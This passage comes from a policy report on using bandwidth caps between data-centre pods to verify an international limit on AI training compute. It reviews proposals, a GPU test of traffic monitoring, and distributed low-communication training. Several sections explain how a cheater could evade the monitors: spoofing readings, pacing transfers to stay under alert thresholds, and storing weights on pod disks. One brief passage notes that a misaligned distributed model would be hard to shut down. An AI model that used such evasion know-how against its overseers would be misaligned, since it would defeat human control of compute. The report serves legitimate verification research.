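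A government that changed its mind could leave the agreement just as easily. Scher and Thiergart compare this to the United States' withdrawal from the JCPOA, the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Cameras would show that a country had switched its pods to the fast setting, but they couldn't prevent the switch.

The other side's warning time would depend on the ceiling. Once reconnected, the 16,384 H100s used to train Llama would take less than two days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which leaves little time for diplomacy. The same chips would take almost five years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but a million H100s could do it in a month.

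If an agreement had to last for decades, Scher and Thiergart would want a more permanent restriction than networking equipment can provide. They add that restrictions inside the chips would also be hard to maintain for that long, because a state that openly defied the agreement could build its own unrestricted chips. The reversibility of networking restrictions is therefore a bigger disadvantage in the first months after a country leaves than in the long run.

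### How ready the design is

Scher and Thiergart rate the limit's feasibility as high, meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and expect it to take less than two years to develop and introduce. Because the Fixed Set requires new chips, they rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take three to five years. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

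Operators would have to slow down the existing links between pods, and someone would probably have to develop the switchable device. Until then, unplugging cables would work. Scher and Thiergart expect the device to be cheap to develop, since existing equipment should need few changes, but inspectors and physical security could cost more. They consider hidden connections a harder problem than the device, but one the parties could probably solve.

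Scher and Thiergart offer 1 Mb/s as an example and leave the final number to people with better data. AI companies would have to explain how they serve their models, and the cap would have to allow for combinations of data and pipeline parallelism. If new techniques let a pod process more text, Scher and Thiergart would probably make the pod smaller instead of raising the cap. They doubt that low-communication training will ever need as little bandwidth as sending tokens does, but they expect to revise the cap as methods improve.

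The proposal also leaves open how to handle images, audio and video, which may need more bandwidth than the cap allows. One option is to limit some pods to text and let others work with larger files under closer supervision. Another is to cap only the data leaving the pod, so that a model could receive images and videos but reply only in text.

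## A test on four GPUs, and whether ordinary inference fits under the limit

Scher and Thiergart calculated their limit theoretically. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test on real chips, from a project that Scher supervised. They examined whether the gap between training and inference appears in practice, whether images and video close it, and whether a cheater can avoid detection by communicating less often.

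### Two servers and a counter

The test used two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Each server stood in for a pod, and a single 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) link connected them. The two chips inside a server communicated at about 32 GB/s, compared with about 600 GB/s in a production A100 system, so the connection within a server was less than three times as fast as the link between servers.

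The servers ran three kinds of job:

- **Forbidden training.** Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion weights, trained for 400 steps on web text. A 3.7-billion-weight version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, did something similar. Both runs split the weights across all four chips, so the servers exchanged weights and gradients at every step.
- **Permitted inference.** Llama 2 70B answered text prompts, Stable Diffusion XL drew images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and Wan2.2 made five-second video clips.
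- **Disguised training.** Llama 3.1 8B trained again with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains its own copy of the model and the servers combine results only occasionally, here every 500 steps.

A small program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database. One alert would go off if traffic between the servers exceeded 1 MB/s, and another if it exceeded 2 GB in an hour. These thresholds equal 8 Mb/s and an average of 4.4 Mb/s, so both are looser than Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mb/s.

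Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose the thresholds partly by looking at graphs of their results. The test therefore shows that some threshold separates these particular jobs, but not that a verifier could have picked it beforehand.

### What crossed the link

| Job | Traffic between the servers |
| --- | --- |
| Standard training | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo training | Nothing between exchanges, then bursts of about 150–200 MB/s |
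| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Less than images, with longer gaps between bursts |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s on average |

Standard training moved at least 200,000 times as much data per second as text inference. The training figures are averages, so they don't show the very short bursts near the link's full speed. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a working cluster for developing language models, where the counters reported once a minute and may also have understated the peaks. Even so, one pod's switches sent between 23 and 1,232 GB/s towards the rest of the network at busy moments, far more than four A100s could.

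The text figure is low partly because the load was light. The model received one request every two seconds and wrote answers of about 500 words, which works out to very roughly 170 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's production servers, which use newer hardware, average about 1,850 tokens per second per chip when generating text. The figure is also low because Llama 2 70B fitted inside one server, so only prompts and answers had to cross the link.

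### Catching DiLoCo and slowing it down

DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Its bursts were still more than a hundred times the 1 MB/s threshold, and the monitor flagged them easily.

A cheater who knew the thresholds would avoid bursts and send each exchange slowly. At 16 bits per weight, one exchange for this model is 16 GB, so sending it without triggering the hourly alert would take eight hours. An alert works much like a cap for a cheater who wants to stay hidden, so the important question is how much a cap slows training.

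Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't measure that. They conclude that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would stop forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, which is clearly right for standard training. Sending 10 TB would take 116 days under the cap, compared with about an hour and a half at 2 GB/s. Sending the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours under the cap, roughly 20 times as long as the standard run's data takes at 2 GB/s. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, it would take nine days, or 160 times as long. If the 100 GB counts both directions together, both slowdowns are half as large. By this rough calculation, only the stricter cap comes near the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want.

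With two servers, though, a cheater wouldn't need to wait that long, because DiLoCo already requires each server to hold the whole model. One server could do the same amount of training alone in about twice the time. If a pod can train the model by itself, a cap can't slow the run by a factor greater than the number of pods. Testing a hundredfold slowdown would therefore take more than a hundred pods, or a good simulation of them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested only a basic version of DiLoCo, and they say they don't know whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic.

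### Who controls the meter

The prototype's biggest weakness is that the prover runs the monitor on its own servers and could change the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" and say an average developer could mask a violation without much effort. They offer it as a domestic confidence-building measure that a company could install with a couple of person-weeks of engineering and no new equipment.

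A security chip could sign the readings to show that nobody had altered them. But a signature can't rule out an unmonitored cable, so the prover would also have to show that the monitor covers every link between the servers.

The 1 MB/s alert also checks traffic only once every 15 seconds, so a cheater could send data between readings until the hourly total revealed it. A hard cap doesn't have this problem because it holds the data back instead of reporting it afterwards.

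Hardware could enforce the cap so that the prover no longer controls it. In 2026, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each *tray*, a drawer in a rack that holds a few chips, using data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite its success as evidence that interconnect limits are viable, but they give no speeds or results of attacks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's current project as a pilot system with network taps for re-running declared work. Much of that larger project is at an early stage. According to *Fides*, an open-source testbed for verification taps, Amodo graded the 17 pieces of engineering the project needs and found only four of them active.

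A limit on a tray's network card would also leave some links unrestricted. In a 72-chip rack, copper cables connect the trays directly, so the chips could still exchange data at full speed and the whole rack would effectively be the pod.

Lucid Computing would put the cap at the pod's boundary instead, in a separate device that delays excess traffic. The prover and the verifier could each build their own device, and the operator would connect the two in series. Data would pass only as fast as the stricter device allowed, so neither side could loosen the cap alone. The prover would still worry about the verifier's device leaking data, but only encrypted traffic has to pass through it.

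The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose has to do more work because it must also compute hashes. Their software simulation handles only 39 Mb/s, but that would still be enough for dozens of pods capped at 1 Mb/s each, so a verifier could probably both keep records and enforce a limit.

According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, governments could securely introduce limiters that cap bandwidth as low as 100 Kb/s with a year's lead time. That is a tenth of Scher and Thiergart's cap. If the post is right, the lowest workable cap depends on how much bandwidth inference needs rather than on how low the limiters can go.

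### How much text a busy pod handles

Scher and Thiergart's figure of 85 KB/s for inference came from a 2024 model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin make a newer estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, on a group of 72 GPUs. They take 10,000 tokens per second as the rough upper end of what current chips achieve:

72 GPUs × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB/s, or 11.5 Mb/s

This estimate is more than 11 times the 2024 cap. It is slightly above the 1–10 Mb/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider reasonable, and above the 1 MB/s hard limit they derive from their experiment. They describe the estimate as imprecise and use it only to show that training needs far more bandwidth than inference.

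Training still needs far more bandwidth than inference, but the gap is smaller for R1 than for Llama 3.1 405B. R1's gradient is 1.342 TB, so a ten-second training step would need about 134 GB/s in each direction. That is about 93,000 times the inference traffic, compared with 1.5 million times for Llama. R1 has a larger gradient than Llama but uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, so the same chips can process many more tokens, which produces more inference traffic.

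Production figures support the same conclusion. Cankaya quotes DeepSeek's averages for servers with eight H800 GPUs, each of which either reads about 73,700 tokens a second, including cached input, or writes about 14,800. A pod of 16 such servers, with three reading and 13 writing (close to the mix Cankaya assumes), would take in about 221,000 tokens a second and send out about 192,000.

Lucid Computing estimates the traffic for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s serving a model that has 6 trillion weights and uses 400 billion of them for each token. It divides 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second by 8 × 10^11 operations per token to get 450,000 input tokens a second. Lucid Computing describes 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second as half of the rack's maximum speed, but by SemiAnalysis' figures it is the full maximum. Half of the maximum would give 225,000 tokens a second, which would be more realistic.

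| Estimate | Chips | Tokens per second | At 17 bits per token | At 1 bit per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and Thiergart, Llama 3.1 405B | 128 H100s | 40,000 in | 0.68 Mb/s | 0.04 Mb/s |
| DeepSeek's production averages | 128 H800s | 221,000 in | 3.8 Mb/s | 0.22 Mb/s |
| | | 192,000 out | 3.3 Mb/s | 0.19 Mb/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, DeepSeek-R1 | 72 current GPUs | 720,000 | 12.2 Mb/s | 0.72 Mb/s |
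| Lucid Computing, 6 trillion weights | 72 GB200s | 450,000 in | 7.7 Mb/s | 0.45 Mb/s |
| | | 100,000 out | 1.7 Mb/s | 0.10 Mb/s |

The newer estimates all exceed 1 Mb/s at 17 bits per token but fit under it at one bit. For R1, one bit per token is 90 KB/s, below the cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s). Scher and Thiergart mentioned compression as a way to lower the cap, but with current models and chips, operators would need it just to stay under the original one.

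Reaching one bit per token takes more than an ordinary compression program, which shrinks English text to roughly two or three bits per character, or around ten bits per token. For R1, that would still be about 7 Mb/s. Going much lower requires a language model that predicts each token, so that the sender transmits only what the model fails to predict. The pod and a server outside it would both have to run this model on all the text. Their predictions would have to match exactly, or the receiver would decode the wrong text, so the rounding differences that complicate re-running would be a problem here too. The pod's own answers should compress better than users' prompts, because a model has already assigned high probability to the words in them.

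The formatting around each token would have to stay outside the pod, because at the 250 bytes per token that Cankaya assumes, the DeepSeek pod's output alone would be 385 Mb/s.

Raising the cap would be simpler but less secure. Suppose the parties chose 20 Mb/s (2.5 MB/s) so that R1's tokens could pass uncompressed. If a cheater reduced R1's training traffic 10,000-fold, as Scher and Thiergart assume is possible, the training would need 13.4 MB/s, and the cap would slow it only about fivefold.

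Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let a prover negotiate a higher threshold by showing that its inference needs one. The prover would have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and the verifier would have little to check its claims against. Cankaya lists the composition of traffic entering and leaving AI data centres as an open question.

AI agents add to the uncertainty. Under Lucid Computing's design, a pod may only answer inference requests, so an agent that searches the web or runs code has to do so on machines outside the pod. Each result comes back into the pod as a new request. Lucid Computing calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers, but expects that most could meet it with modest re-engineering.

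### Images and video

Image generation stayed below 1 MB/s in the experiment, at 700 KB/s, but the server had two old chips and received one request every two seconds. The server sent about 1.4 MB per image, a little under half the size of the raw pixels. At 700 KB/s, it would send 2.5 GB in an hour and set off the hourly alert.

The result also doesn't apply to larger pods. A pod of 128 chips would contain 64 of these servers and send about 45 MB/s, or 360 Mb/s. Stronger compression might reduce that about tenfold, but the rate would still be dozens of times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Per chip, the test's 1 MB/s limit was about 500 times as high as theirs.

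Video generation caused less traffic because each clip took so much computation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only short, low-resolution clips, and a faster model or chip would generate more traffic.

Models that read images take in large files and put out text. Lucid Computing assumes 50 to 150 bytes of image data per token and estimates that a busy rack receives 30–60 MB/s of input. That input rate is the main reason its cap is as high as 1 Gb/s. Services that turn documents into lists of numbers for search have heavy output, up to about 10 MB/s, and those lists would be hard to tell from compressed gradients.

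Separate caps for each direction would handle much of this. Pods that read images would have a slow outgoing connection, and pods that draw them would have a slow incoming one. Neither kind of pod could take part in ordinary data parallelism. A pod that edits images or video would need fast connections in both directions, so it would need some other form of supervision.

A fast incoming connection could also help a cheater who trained a model elsewhere and only needed the pods to send back text. At 60 MB/s, the cheater could load a new copy of Llama's weights in under four hours instead of 75 days.

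### Saved state passed between servers

When a model reads a prompt, it saves some intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to reread the whole text before writing each new word. These results are called the *KV cache* (for "keys" and "values"). Llama 3.1 405B saves 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers. At 16 bits per number, that is 516 KB per token, over 200,000 times the size of the token itself. DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, uses a more compact form that takes about 70 KB per token.

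Large services often process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, so the KV cache has to move between them. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek does this, with four servers in each group that processes prompts and 18 in each group that generates answers. The practice is common enough that AMD's software for checking clusters tests KV-cache transfer speed.

This traffic is comparable to training traffic. At DeepSeek's rates, a server processing 73,700 input tokens a second would pass on about 5.2 GB/s of cache. Sixteen of them would pass on 83 GB/s, compared with 134 GB/s for R1's gradients. No cap could allow these transfers between pods and still block training, so both groups of servers have to be in the same pod. Cankaya suggests that pods of a few hundred chips would be large enough.

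Operators also keep caches between requests so that a user can continue a long conversation without waiting for the model to reprocess it. If the next message goes to a different pod, sending the cache there is impractical under a 1 Mb/s cap, because the cache for 1,000 tokens of Llama would take 69 minutes to transfer. Sending the same text again takes about 17 milliseconds, and the new pod can rebuild the cache from it.

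Even the text of a long conversation can use a lot of bandwidth. At 17 bits per token, a history of 100,000 tokens uses the pod's whole allowance for 1.7 seconds, so the pod could accept only about 35 such requests a minute. The operator would do better to send each user back to the pod that already has the cache, so that only the new text crosses the boundary.

Lucid Computing's random routing means a conversation's cache can't be kept in one pod for reuse. Any request could go to any pod, so each has to carry its full history. That works under a cap of 1 Gb/s but would be difficult under a very tight one. Also, if pods keep caches on internal disks, a cheater could use the same disks to hold parts of a forbidden model. Lucid Computing would make operators declare their disks and would limit how much disk storage each pod may have.

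Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test any of this. Their inference jobs ran without KV-cache optimisations, and no job had to pass saved state between the servers.

### Models larger than a pod

Each of DeepSeek's writing groups has 18 servers, or 144 chips, which is more than the 128 in Scher and Thiergart's example pod. Adding a reading group brings the total to 176 chips. The operator could rearrange its service, probably losing some efficiency, or the parties could allow larger pods.

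Splitting a model between two capped pods isn't practical. Llama's activations take about 33 KB per token, so a 1 Mb/s connection could pass fewer than four tokens a second, shared among all users of both pods.

Newer hardware makes such splits less necessary. SemiAnalysis lists 0.64 TB of memory for a server with eight H100s, 13.4 TB for a rack of 72 GB200s and 20 TB for the newer GB300 version. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* gives 31 TB for the company's 72-chip Helios rack. A model with 6 trillion weights takes 6 TB at 8 bits per weight, so it would fit in any of these racks with room for the caches.

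The same racks are also good at training. One rack of GB200s has about as much computing power as 180 H100s. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, Helios has enough memory to train a model with 1.9 trillion weights, nearly five times the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A limit of 128 chips per pod would therefore allow much more training on these racks than it did on H100s, so an agreement would have to define pods by computing power and memory. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, even one GB200 rack would be too much, because it could exceed the ceiling in just over five months without sending data across its boundary.

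## Training spread over slow links

When Scher and Thiergart chose their 1 Mb/s cap, they based their allowance for low-communication training, 13.1 MB/s per pod, on small experiments. Several groups have since trained models with billions of weights over ordinary internet connections.

### How DiLoCo works

Most of these projects build on a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced. The name is short for distributed low-communication training. DiLoCo lets each pod train alone for a while before it exchanges anything:

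1. Every pod starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each pod takes H *local steps* without contacting the others, so the copies drift apart.
3. Each pod subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result has one number per weight and captures everything the pod learned in those H steps.
4. The pods average their differences.
5. An *outer optimiser* applies the average to the starting weights. It has momentum, so each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. This worked much better than simply averaging the weights.
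6. Every pod receives the updated weights, and the next round begins.

Written as formulas:

average difference = mean over all pods of (starting weights − pod's new weights)

updated weights = outer optimiser (starting weights, average difference)

Each exchange is as large as a gradient exchange but happens H times less often. If a central server does the averaging, a pod's average bandwidth in each direction is

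bytes per second = N × b ÷ (8 × c × H × T)

where N is the number of weights, b the bits per number, c the compression factor and T the seconds per step. With 405 billion weights, 16 bits, 100-fold compression, 100 local steps and 6.2 seconds, this gives Scher and Thiergart's 13.1 MB/s.

The formula seems to imply that larger models need more bandwidth, but T grows with N. A model with twice as many weights has twice as much to send, and each step also takes twice as long, so the two effects cancel. What matters is how fast the pod computes and how much text it processes per step. (Mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-R1 are an exception, because their gradients are large for the amount of computation.)

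A pod of 16 chips needs an eighth of the bandwidth of a pod of 128 if both process the same amount of text per step. Making pods smaller without lowering the bandwidth cap would therefore make the cap less restrictive for any model that still fits in the smaller pod.

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, since each pod sends its whole difference at once. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor detected their DiLoCo run from these bursts. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, in which there are 24 fragments and a pod sends one at every step. Traffic is then nearly constant, so the formula's average bandwidth is the right figure to compare with a cap.

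### Compressing what the pods send

Developers can shrink each exchange with *quantisation*, which uses fewer bits for each number, and *sparsification*, which sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both discard information, so many methods add *error feedback*, in which the pod records what it left out and adds it to the next difference. For example, if the pod sends only changes larger than 1, a weight change of 0.3 per round is too small to send on its own, but after four rounds the stored total is 1.2 and the pod sends it.

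*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) combines all three techniques with DiLoCo's local steps in a method called SparseLoCo. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it for the largest decentralised model trained to completion so far. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

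64 × (2 + 12) bits ÷ 4,096 weights ≈ 0.22 bits per weight

They describe this as more than 146-fold compression, which is correct if the uncompressed numbers have 32 bits. Scher and Thiergart start from 16 bits, which makes it 73-fold, somewhat less than the 100-fold they allowed for.

Quantisation alone reaches its limit sooner. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that, in a test with a 2-billion-weight model, quantising the differences to 4 bits raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but quantising them to 2 bits raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo can use 2 bits, perhaps because its error feedback also carries the rounding errors forward.

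Compression saves less when pods take more local steps between exchanges, because more weights change noticeably over a longer interval and sparsification can leave out fewer of them. The savings from the two methods therefore can't simply be multiplied. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) measured this on a 3-billion-weight model. Pods could leave out 97.1% of the numbers with 4 local steps and 95.6% with 16. The share they had to send thus rose from 2.9% to 4.4%, so exchanging a quarter as often reduced the traffic only about 2.6-fold. The experiment used reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers, and the effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary training.

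### From 150 million weights to 100 billion

The first DiLoCo experiments were small by current standards. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million weights on eight workers, which exchanged their weight changes every 500 steps. They measured *perplexity*, where a lower number means better predictions. DiLoCo scored 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of text and computation. A single worker that did all the steps one after another reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Less frequent exchanges made predictions somewhat worse, with perplexity 2.9% higher when workers exchanged every 1,000 steps than when they exchanged every 50.

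Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, repeated the experiment in 2024 under the name OpenDiLoCo and extended it to a model with 1.1 billion weights. An earlier method, CocktailSGD, achieved 117-fold compression by combining quantisation with sparsification, but it did so in fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that has already been trained. The largest models it was used on had 20 billion weights, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

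Later runs were much larger:

| Run | Weights and training text | Connections | Reported efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion, 1 trillion tokens | Internet | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion tokens | 110 Mb/s up, 500 Mb/s down | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | 2–5 Gb/s between US regions | About as fast as in one data centre |
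| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion, 500 billion tokens | At least 200 Mb/s down | 63% of a central cluster's |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion, 1.1 billion tokens | Median 856 Mb/s up, 1,322 Mb/s down | 65% of data-centre speed while training |

The efficiency figures measure different things. For example, the share of time that chips spend computing doesn't show whether the model learns less from each token.

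Covenant-72B came closest to a normal large training run. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, then exchanged differences for about 70 seconds. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues attribute these gaps mainly to the training text and recipe rather than to the slow links, but the comparison isn't controlled enough to settle this. The whole run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, half the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement and about 1/80 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

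Google's test used eight groups of chips in different parts of the United States. Decoupled DiLoCo ran about as fast as it did in one data centre, whereas ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The links ran at 2–5 Gb/s (Google DeepMind, 2026), which existing connections between data centres can provide fairly easily. This speed is at least 2,000 times the proposed cap.

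The other two runs used pipeline parallelism, so no participant needed enough memory for the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which 330 contributors joined over 40 days, mostly with consumer graphics cards. The model was split into seven stages, and its design restricted the activations passing between them so that they could be compressed to a hundredth of their usual size. Machines holding the same stage averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps. Training continued even though contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the model ended up only slightly worse than expected from a centrally trained reference. The reference used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm from the compression itself.

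Orion-100B was a two-day test of the system on 48 separate A100s in five US data centres, and it didn't produce a finished model. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the training phases ran at 65% of data-centre speed, but synchronising the weights took another 22 minutes for every 100 minutes of training, which reduced the speed over the whole cycle to about 53%. The company 0G reports a 107-billion-weight model trained over 1 Gb/s links with 357 times less communication than the standard method.

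At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest models. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models. Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips, not because of bandwidth. A government that already owned millions of chips wouldn't have that problem.

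Training spread over slow links would lose some efficiency, because each copy of the model contributes less to the others as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI cites measurements in which going from one group of chips to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If the trend held, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single cluster.

### An estimate for small, unregistered sites

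MIRI's draft agreement would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates what a developer could do with sites below that limit. Rahman also works at MIRI, and his simulator makes these assumptions:

- The sites have 100 Mb/s internet connections with a delay of 100 milliseconds.
- The developer has plenty of money, and the authorities are actively looking for it.
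- Training lasts at most 740 days. With the slower progress Rahman expects under an agreement, a longer run would lose to one that started later with better chips and algorithms.
- Compressing the differences 150-fold wastes 1% of the computation, based on Covenant-72B.
- Long gaps between exchanges waste another 2–10%. Combining many copies is usually the largest loss, and leaves between 15% and 90% of the computation useful.

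Sites this small can't hold very large models, so the developer would have to train a smaller one on more text than is efficient. To account for this, the last column below gives the computation a single cluster would need to train an equally good model of the most efficient size.

| Training computation after distribution losses | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
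| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

A low ceiling on training compute looks very weak on these figures. Two sites could exceed 10^24 FLOP, partly because the simulated chips train in an 8-bit format, at twice the 16-bit speed used to count H100-equivalents. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is stronger, because exceeding it would take thousands of sites and the resulting model would be only as good as one trained efficiently with a fifth of the compute.

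The large estimates are also the least certain. Rahman fitted the efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers most of these extrapolations pessimistic for the developer, but he assumes that the developer has enough fresh text and that every site finishes its work on time. Two years is a long time to keep such a project secret. Rahman argues that a six-month limit wouldn't change the conclusion, although a developer would need about four times as much hardware to reach the same total computation.

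### Rahman's countermeasures

Rahman's main proposal is to define a cluster by memory as well as computing speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay under a limit on speed while holding over three times the memory of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 GB. He would therefore also require registration above 1,280 GB. An ordinary eight-chip server has half that and would remain exempt.

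The change would reduce the largest model a single unregistered site could train from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. The added cost would hardly deter a government, but investigators would have more chances to find one of the sites.

Rahman rates the measures as follows:

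| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Slower internet connections for everyone | High | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

A registry works well here because distributed training wastes computation and so needs more chips than training on a single cluster. Financial investigators could also look for the purchases. A private company would struggle to hide $441 million of AI hardware, though a state could probably hide the spending in a military budget.

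Rahman expects whistleblowers to be more useful against training spread over many sites than against a single secret data centre, because someone has to install and repair the equipment at every site. This argument is convincing for 4,706 sites but much less so for 34, which a small team could maintain. Inspectors who found one site might be able to trace the others, but Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods can continue when some sites drop out.

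### Oversight and shutdown

*Distributed and decentralised training* (Kryś et al., 2025) considers the wider effects on governance. Dangerous capabilities could spread to more developers, governments would have less oversight of who was training what, and a misused or misaligned model would be harder to shut down. The paper doesn't estimate whether small sites could train a frontier model, which Rahman tries to do.

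The Pluralis-8B training run lost contributors hundreds of times without stopping, so seizing a few machines would have done little to shut it down. However, Pluralis controlled who could join and ran the first and last stages of the model on its own machines, so a court order against the company would probably have ended the run. In Covenant-72B, every participant held a complete copy of the model, so anyone who kept their copy could have continued training alone, but more slowly.

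### Internet speed is still far above the cap

Rahman's results are about hidden sites with ordinary internet connections. An interconnect limit applies to known pods in declared data centres, and a limit of 1 Mb/s allows only a hundredth of the bandwidth he assumes. Evidence that training works over the internet therefore weakens the case for any rule that exempts small sites, but it doesn't show that training would work under the interconnect limit.

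Rahman's figures suggest that slower links greatly increase the cost of the hardware needed for training. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the simulated developer needs $13 million of hardware with 1 Gb/s links, $31 million with 100 Mb/s, $119 million with 30 Mb/s and $2.8 billion with 10 Mb/s, the slowest speed he simulated. He advises against capping the bandwidth of household internet connections because nobody could audit every customer and the public would object. Those objections don't apply to inspectors who already control a data centre's switches.

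The most bandwidth-efficient result in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also requires bandwidth well above the cap. By its calculations, two data centres training a 5-billion-weight model would need 30 Mb/s to keep their chips busy half the time, even with 4-bit differences and five-second steps.

Covenant-72B comes closer. At 0.22 bits per weight, each participant had about 2 GB to upload per round. Over a 21-minute round, this averages 1.6 MB/s, or 12.5 times the cap of 125 KB/s. (Uploading 2 GB at the stated 110 Mb/s would take about 145 seconds rather than 70, so either the connections were faster or the uploads were smaller. If the uploads were half the size, the bandwidth would be about six times the cap.) Downloads were larger, because each participant fetched everyone else's differences. With 20 participants, this came to about 30 MB/s, or 240 times the cap.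 A central server could send back a single average, but would have to compress it again to make it as small as one upload.

Each participant also had about a twelfth of the computing power of a pod in Scher and Thiergart's example. To account for this, the table below applies published settings to a pod of 128 H100s training Llama 3.1 405B. It assumes that downloads are no larger than uploads, which favours the cheater.

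| Settings | Reduction in traffic | Bandwidth each way | Slowdown at 125 KB/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1: 100 local steps, 8 bits per weight | 200-fold | 653 MB/s | 5,200-fold |
| Covenant-72B: 30 local steps, 0.22 bits per weight | 2,200-fold | 60 MB/s | 480-fold |
| Scher and Thiergart's assumption | 10,000-fold | 13.1 MB/s | 105-fold |
| Covenant-72B's compression with DiLoCo's 500 local steps | 37,000-fold | 3.6 MB/s | 29-fold |

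Even with Covenant-72B's settings, this training would need over four times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart assumed, so the cap would slow it by much more than 105-fold. However, each Covenant-72B participant processed three times as much text per step as a Llama pod. If the Llama pods processed as much, they would need 20 MB/s, and the slowdown would fall to about 160-fold.

The last row falls short of the hundredfold target, but it combines compression from a 72-billion-weight model with an exchange interval tested mainly on a 150-million-weight model. The combined saving would probably be smaller than the product of the two. If the share of numbers to be sent kept growing by half for every fourfold increase in local steps, as in the reinforcement-learning experiment, the pod would need about 8 MB/s and the slowdown would be roughly 66-fold. Nobody has published a large run with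 both settings, so it isn't clear how good the resulting model would be.

With Covenant-72B's compression, the pods would have to take more than 14,000 local steps between exchanges to avoid the slowdown entirely. They would then combine their work only about 65 times during the Llama run. DiLoCo's published tests stop at 2,000 local steps.

Pipeline parallelism has also improved, but not enough to fit under the cap. Pluralis-8B's 100-fold compression of activations matches the reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for when they considered splitting one model across pods. The run processed about 170,000 tokens a second, split among around 15 machines at each middle stage, so each machine handled about 11,000 of them. If the compressed activations kept their 32-bit format, each machine would have needed at least 37 Mb/s in each direction. Most of these machines had a single consumer or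 workstation graphics card, while the cap would allow an entire pod of 128 H100s only 1 Mb/s.

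## Training that sends little between pods

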